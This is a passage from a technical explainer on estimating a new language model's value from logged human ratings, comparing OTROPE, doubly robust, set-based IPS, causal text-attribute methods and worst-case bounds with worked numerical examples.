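4. Give the logged responses weights that add up to 1, choosing them so that the weighted log lies as close as possible to the new responses. Closeness here means the Wasserstein distance, as in DIAL. Finding the cheapest way to move one set of points onto the other is called *optimal transport*.
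5. Average the judges' scores for the new responses and add the weighted average of their errors on the logged ones.

As a formula, with weights wᵢ from step 4,

V̂ = (1/N) Σ m̂(xⱼ, ỹⱼ) + Σ wᵢ · [ rᵢ − m̂(xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

Because the weights are not fixed in advance, the plan with the smallest total distance matches each new response to its nearest logged one. The weight of a logged response is therefore the share of new responses that are closer to it than to any other logged response. In effect, OTROPE corrects each new score by the judges' error on the nearest logged response. The software smooths the matching by spreading each match over several neighbours.

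Suppose the log contains no C, and C's embedding is closer to B's than to A's. The judges score A correctly but score B 0.1 too high. The table compares two possible errors on C, whose true value is 0.80 in both cases. The unweighted correction, known as *prediction-powered inference*, adds the judges' average error in the log.

| Judges' score for C | Direct method | Unweighted correction | Doubly robust | Matched to B |
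|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high by 0.1, as for B | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Too low by 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Matching gives the right answer in the first row, where the judges make the same error on C as on B, but it makes a poor estimate worse in the second row.

The doubly robust estimator barely changes the direct method's result in either row. Xiang and colleagues prove more generally that the estimator's correction can't exceed the average importance weight in the log times the judges' largest error, so it almost vanishes when nearly all the logged weights are close to zero. In the two most extreme settings of their simulation, the average weight was below 0.001 in 95% of runs, and the doubly robust estimator had practically the same error as the direct method. Because the weights average 1 over all possible logs, a few logs must have enormous weights, which makes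 the estimator's variance large.

OTROPE has its own overlap assumption, which is that every region of embedding space containing new responses has a positive chance of containing logged ones. It also assumes that the judges' error on a response depends only on its embedding, and that the errors on two responses differ by at most L times the distance between their embeddings. Under these assumptions, the estimate converges to the truth as the sets of logged and new responses grow. It also converges if the judges become accurate, whatever the weights.

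The guaranteed rate of convergence is very slow. Part of the error bound shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of logged records and d is the effective dimension of the embeddings, which Xiang and colleagues estimate at 24 to 29. At d = 24, halving that part takes about 17 million (2²⁴) times as many records. Evidence for good results with only a few thousand records therefore has to come from experiments rather than this theorem.

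### How well did OTROPE work?

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on two collections of human preferences. Each record compared a response from the old or new model with one from another model, and a policy's value was the share of these comparisons it won. In Chatbot Arena, the logged responses came from Koala, a 13-billion-parameter model, and the targets were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In RewardBench 2, the logged responses came from three Llama and Qwen models, and the targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a mix of its responses with human ones. Five small language models served as judges, and a trained network combined their verdicts. The table gives the average absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1.

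| Method | Arena: GPT-4 | Arena: GPT-3.5 Turbo | RewardBench 2: Claude | RewardBench 2: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.273 | 0.263 |
| Doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.125 | 0.129 |
| Unweighted correction | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.139 | 0.105 |
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.103 | 0.071 |

OTROPE had the smallest error in every column, and also when the judges decided by majority vote. But the models' probabilities were unavailable, so IPS and the doubly robust estimator used weights estimated by a classifier trained to separate old responses from new ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show how they would have performed with exact weights.

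Much of the gain didn't require matching. For the mixed target, the judges alone had an error of 0.256. Adding their unweighted average error on the log as a correction reduced this to 0.105, and using OTROPE's weights reduced it to 0.071.

The weights also seem unstable on RewardBench 2. For Claude, the standard deviation over ten runs was 0.077, compared with 0.003 for the doubly robust estimator, even though each run used 1,400 of the same 1,408 logged records. Xiang and colleagues attribute the variation to the mixture of models in the data. A developer who ran the method once could get an error much larger than the average.

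To check overlap, they divided each new response's distance to its nearest logged response by its distance to the nearest other new response. The ratio was about 1 on Chatbot Arena. On RewardBench 2 it was almost 6, and 94% of the new responses had a ratio above 2, which they take as a sign of weaker overlap. But the distances to the logged responses were only about a tenth larger on RewardBench 2 than on Chatbot Arena. The ratio was high mainly because the new responses were very close to each other, perhaps because some were near-duplicates. A ratio of 1 also doesn't establish that the log covers the new responses, because they can be as far from each other as they are from the logged ones.

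The choice of embedding also mattered. Xiang and colleagues normally compressed each embedding to 128 numbers. When they used 64, the error for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0.010 to 0.076, only slightly below the unweighted correction's 0.080. In most cases, simple word counts did about as well as the neural embeddings or better, which makes it less certain that matching on meaning produced the gains.

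### When similar embeddings hide a difference

Suppose 10% of the new model's answers contain an invented citation but otherwise resemble good logged answers. The embeddings barely differ, so every distance check would show good coverage. The judges score these answers like sound ones, but people who check the citation rate them 0.1 instead of 0.8. Matching pairs them with sound answers, on which the judges were right, so it adds no correction. The estimate is too high by 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.07, and more logs of sound answers wouldn't reduce the error.

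Fine-tuning could make such cases more common if the reward model relies on similar features. Ratings of a small random sample of new responses can reveal the problem if the raters have time to check the facts.

A more detailed representation would distinguish the invented citations, but it could also separate every new response from every old one. *Beyond IPS* notes that learned weights are useful only when the representation retains the differences between policies. A useful representation therefore has to keep the differences that affect people's reactions and drop the rest. Without ratings of the new text, developers can't be sure which differences affect those reactions.

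### Ranking a fixed set of responses

The logs may be enough to answer a coarser question even when they aren't enough to estimate the full policy value. Trimming, for example, limits the question to text that both models write. Bhargava and colleagues study a setting where the old model lists several responses in order and a person reorders them by preference. They ask only how often the new model's first response would be the person's favourite on the list.

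Ordinary IPS weights each ordered list. If all of A, B and C are on the list, the old model produces the order C, B, A with a probability of 0.0009 and the new one with a probability of 0.47, which gives a weight of 513. But the person's preference depends only on which responses are on the list, so Bhargava and colleagues weight the unordered set S instead:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ [ ν(Sᵢ) / ν₀(Sᵢ) ] · π(aᵢ | Sᵢ)

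Here ν and ν₀ are the probabilities that the new and old models produce the set, a is the person's favourite, and π(a | S) is the probability that the new model would put it first. If people rank every possible response, there is only one set, and its weight is always 1. A record in which someone prefers C then contributes 0.70, the new model's probability of choosing C.

They tested this in a simulation with seven possible responses to each prompt, which can be ranked in 5,040 orders. With 3,000 logged rankings of all seven, ordinary IPS had the largest error of any method, while the set-based version did well. A doubly robust estimator with set-based weights did best when the outcome model had the right form. When noise made the outcome model wrong and people ranked more than four responses, the direct method did worst and set-based IPS came second.

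In a test with real text, the log contained rankings of seven responses to each of 500 prompts. Phi-3 was the logging policy, and the target policies were Llama 3 and mixtures of the two models. Set-based IPS had the smallest error when people ranked more than two responses.

The advantage shrinks quickly if people rank only some of the responses. If each list includes two of A, B and C, the pair of B and C still has a weight of 338. The method also requires someone to put C on the list, so it makes better use of broad feedback but doesn't replace missing feedback.

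### The effect of one attribute

Developers can also ask about a single property of the text, such as whether worked steps raise ratings. The logs must then contain otherwise comparable responses with and without worked steps. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study questions of this kind, such as whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. Polite and rude emails may differ in topic, so a fair comparison must adjust for the rest of the text. But the full text determines whether an email is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text is 0 or 1, and overlap fails.

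Gui and Veitch reduce each text to two numbers, a language model's predictions of the outcome if the text were polite and if it were rude. These predictions keep the information that matters for the outcome and can discard wording that only reveals politeness. Gui and Veitch then use the two numbers to estimate the probability that the text is polite, and use that probability in a doubly robust estimator. They assume that the text contains every common cause of politeness and the outcome, that readers perceive the tone the writer intended, and that the information kept in the predictions doesn't determine the tone. One of the two predictions is always about a version of the text that nobody wrote, so the language model still has to generalize.

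Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, showed how such generalization can go wrong. A representation learned from the full text may encode the attribute itself and so create an overlap failure that the original question didn't have. Let R be the lowest error rate with which any classifier could predict the attribute from the representation. They prove that

share of texts with a probability between α and 1 − α ≤ R / α

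If the probability that a text has the attribute, given its representation, is between α and 1 − α, even the best classifier using that representation is wrong about the text with probability at least α. The share of texts in that range times α therefore can't exceed a classifier's error rate, R. For example, if a classifier errs on only 1% of texts, at most 10% of them can have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

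When the representation used the full text, 99.98% of simulated documents had probabilities outside that range. Deleting the words that defined the attribute reduced this to 1.7%. On real Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, where the attribute was positive or negative wording, Gui and Veitch's estimator left only 2% to 6% of reviews inside the range. Neubrander and colleagues raised this to between 87% and 98% by hiding the positive and negative words while training their language model. For a numerical outcome with weak confounding, the bias was 0.61 without adjustment, 0.11 to 0.18 with versions of Gui and Veitch's estimator, and 0.04 when the words were hidden.

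Removing too much also caused errors. One method erased every linear trace of the attribute from the simulated documents. This restored overlap, but the method's estimates were no better than those from an unadjusted comparison. Because the topics helped predict the attribute, the method had also removed the topic information needed for adjustment.

Hiding words works best when a known list of words defines the attribute, but no such list defines "a good explanation". Knowing the effect of one attribute also isn't enough to determine a policy's value, because fine-tuning may add worked steps, lengthen answers and change their tone all at once, and the effect of each change can depend on the others.

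### Treating every text as different

At the other extreme, each text can count as a separate treatment. In *Causal Inference with High-Dimensional Treatments*, Kramer, Kennedy and Opper (2026) prove that without further assumptions, no method for estimating the average outcome of each of k treatments from n records can guarantee a squared error that shrinks faster than k/n. Most logged texts occur once, so k is at least as large as n and more records of new texts don't help. To get a smaller error, they assume *sparsity*, meaning that the average outcomes stay close to a common baseline overall, for example because only a few treatments differ from it. The error then depends on k only through its logarithm.

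This impossibility result concerns the outcome of every individual text. A policy value is one average, and the logs can give a precise estimate of it when the two models write similar text, even if no text repeats. The result matters for evaluation when the new model relies on texts whose individual outcomes the logs can't supply.

Kramer and colleagues prove that estimation needs some further assumption, but not that the assumption must be sparsity, which is the one they study. Dhawan, Paruthi and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Learning Objectives for High-Dimensional Treatment Effects*, cite the result as proof that estimation needs sparsity. Their own assumption is different, namely that a language model can learn the relation between a text and its average outcome from a limited sample.

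A test of this used 10,000 Amazon reviews, each appearing once. GPT-5.1 supplied the probability that a reader would buy the product, given the review and the product's number of ratings. A small language model trained on weighted outcomes then predicted the average for reviews it had not seen. Its predictions correlated with the true averages at 0.87, compared with 0.19 for a version that used estimated inverse probabilities.

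Averaging the same predictions also gives estimates for groups of reviews. For groups with the same star rating, these estimates had an error of about 6%. For review length, which hardly affected purchases, two of the five models put short and long reviews in the wrong order.

The unseen reviews came from the same population as the training reviews, so the experiment doesn't test a new kind of text, such as C. The simulated buyer was a language model, and its reactions may be easier for another language model to predict than people's.

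### Bounds that need no outcome model

*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) divides the policy value into a part that the logs can identify and a part that they can't. When C is missing, A and B contribute 0.17, as before, and C contributes 0.70 times its unknown average rating. If ratings run from 0 to 1, that average could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the policy value lies between 0.17 and 0.17 + 0.70 = 0.87. These limits are called *worst-case bounds*, or Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski.

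The width of the interval is the unsupported share of the new model's output times the length of the rating scale. More logged records make the ends more precise but don't narrow the interval. The interval contains both the true value of 0.80 and the old model's 0.513, so the logs aren't enough to tell which model is better. If only 5% of the new model's output lacked support, the interval would be 0.05 wide, which is often narrow enough to choose between the models.

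For practical violations, developers have to decide which new responses count as unsupported, such as those with weights above a cap or without close logged neighbours. A cap of 10 gives similar bounds even if the log can contain C. The expected clipped estimate is 0.26 and the lost share is 0.60, so the value lies between 0.26 and 0.26 + 0.60 = 0.86. With few records, developers also need to allow for sampling error in both bounds.

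Khan and colleagues narrow the bounds by assuming that the average outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance between cases. They apply this assumption to the characteristics of the people or items in a log, but the same reasoning works for distances between responses. Suppose C is 0.2 from B and 0.5 from A, and L = 1. C's average rating must be within 0.2 of B's 0.6, so it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the policy value is between 0.45 and 0.73.

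This interval excludes the true value of 0.80, because C's real average is 0.9 and the assumption is false. It may be impossible to detect this from the log. If A and B are 0.4 apart, their ratings differ by only 0.1, well within the limit. With L = 2 the interval is 0.31 to 0.87, which contains the true value but is hardly narrower than the worst-case bounds.

More data can show that the limit L is too small, but only where there are records. On a biological dataset, Khan and colleagues found that the observed outcomes were compatible with L = 2 in 99.5% of samples of 5,000 records, but in only 11% of samples of 10,000. They recommend using knowledge of the subject to choose the distance measure, and reporting results for several values of L. For text, choosing the measure means deciding which differences between responses could change a person's reaction.

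### When to give no estimate

Overlap checks are only a rough guide to whether an estimate is reliable enough to report. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compared several checks with the actual error of inverse propensity scoring (IPS) in 540 test settings. The error correlated with the effective sample size (ESS) at −0.41, with the lack of support at 0.42 and with the largest weight at 0.35. The ESS helped rank risk across logging situations, but not within a single one. A fixed threshold will therefore reject some good estimates and accept some bad ones.

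*Beyond IPS* recommends relying on logged data where overlap is adequate and saving live tests for candidates with a large share of output absent from the logs. The worst-case bounds help identify these candidates. If the interval between them lies entirely above or below the current model's value, the logs are enough to choose between the models. If the interval contains that value, the choice depends on unrated responses, which a single number would hide.

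The developers can also use the bounds to work out what they need to find out. In the example, the new model is better than the old one if C's average rating exceeds (0.513 − 0.17) / 0.70 = 0.49. If 20 people rate Cs and 18 give a thumbs up, a 95% confidence interval for C's average is 0.68 to 0.99. If the results for A and B are known, the interval for the new model's value then shrinks from 0.17–0.87 to 0.65–0.86, which is entirely above the old model's 0.513.
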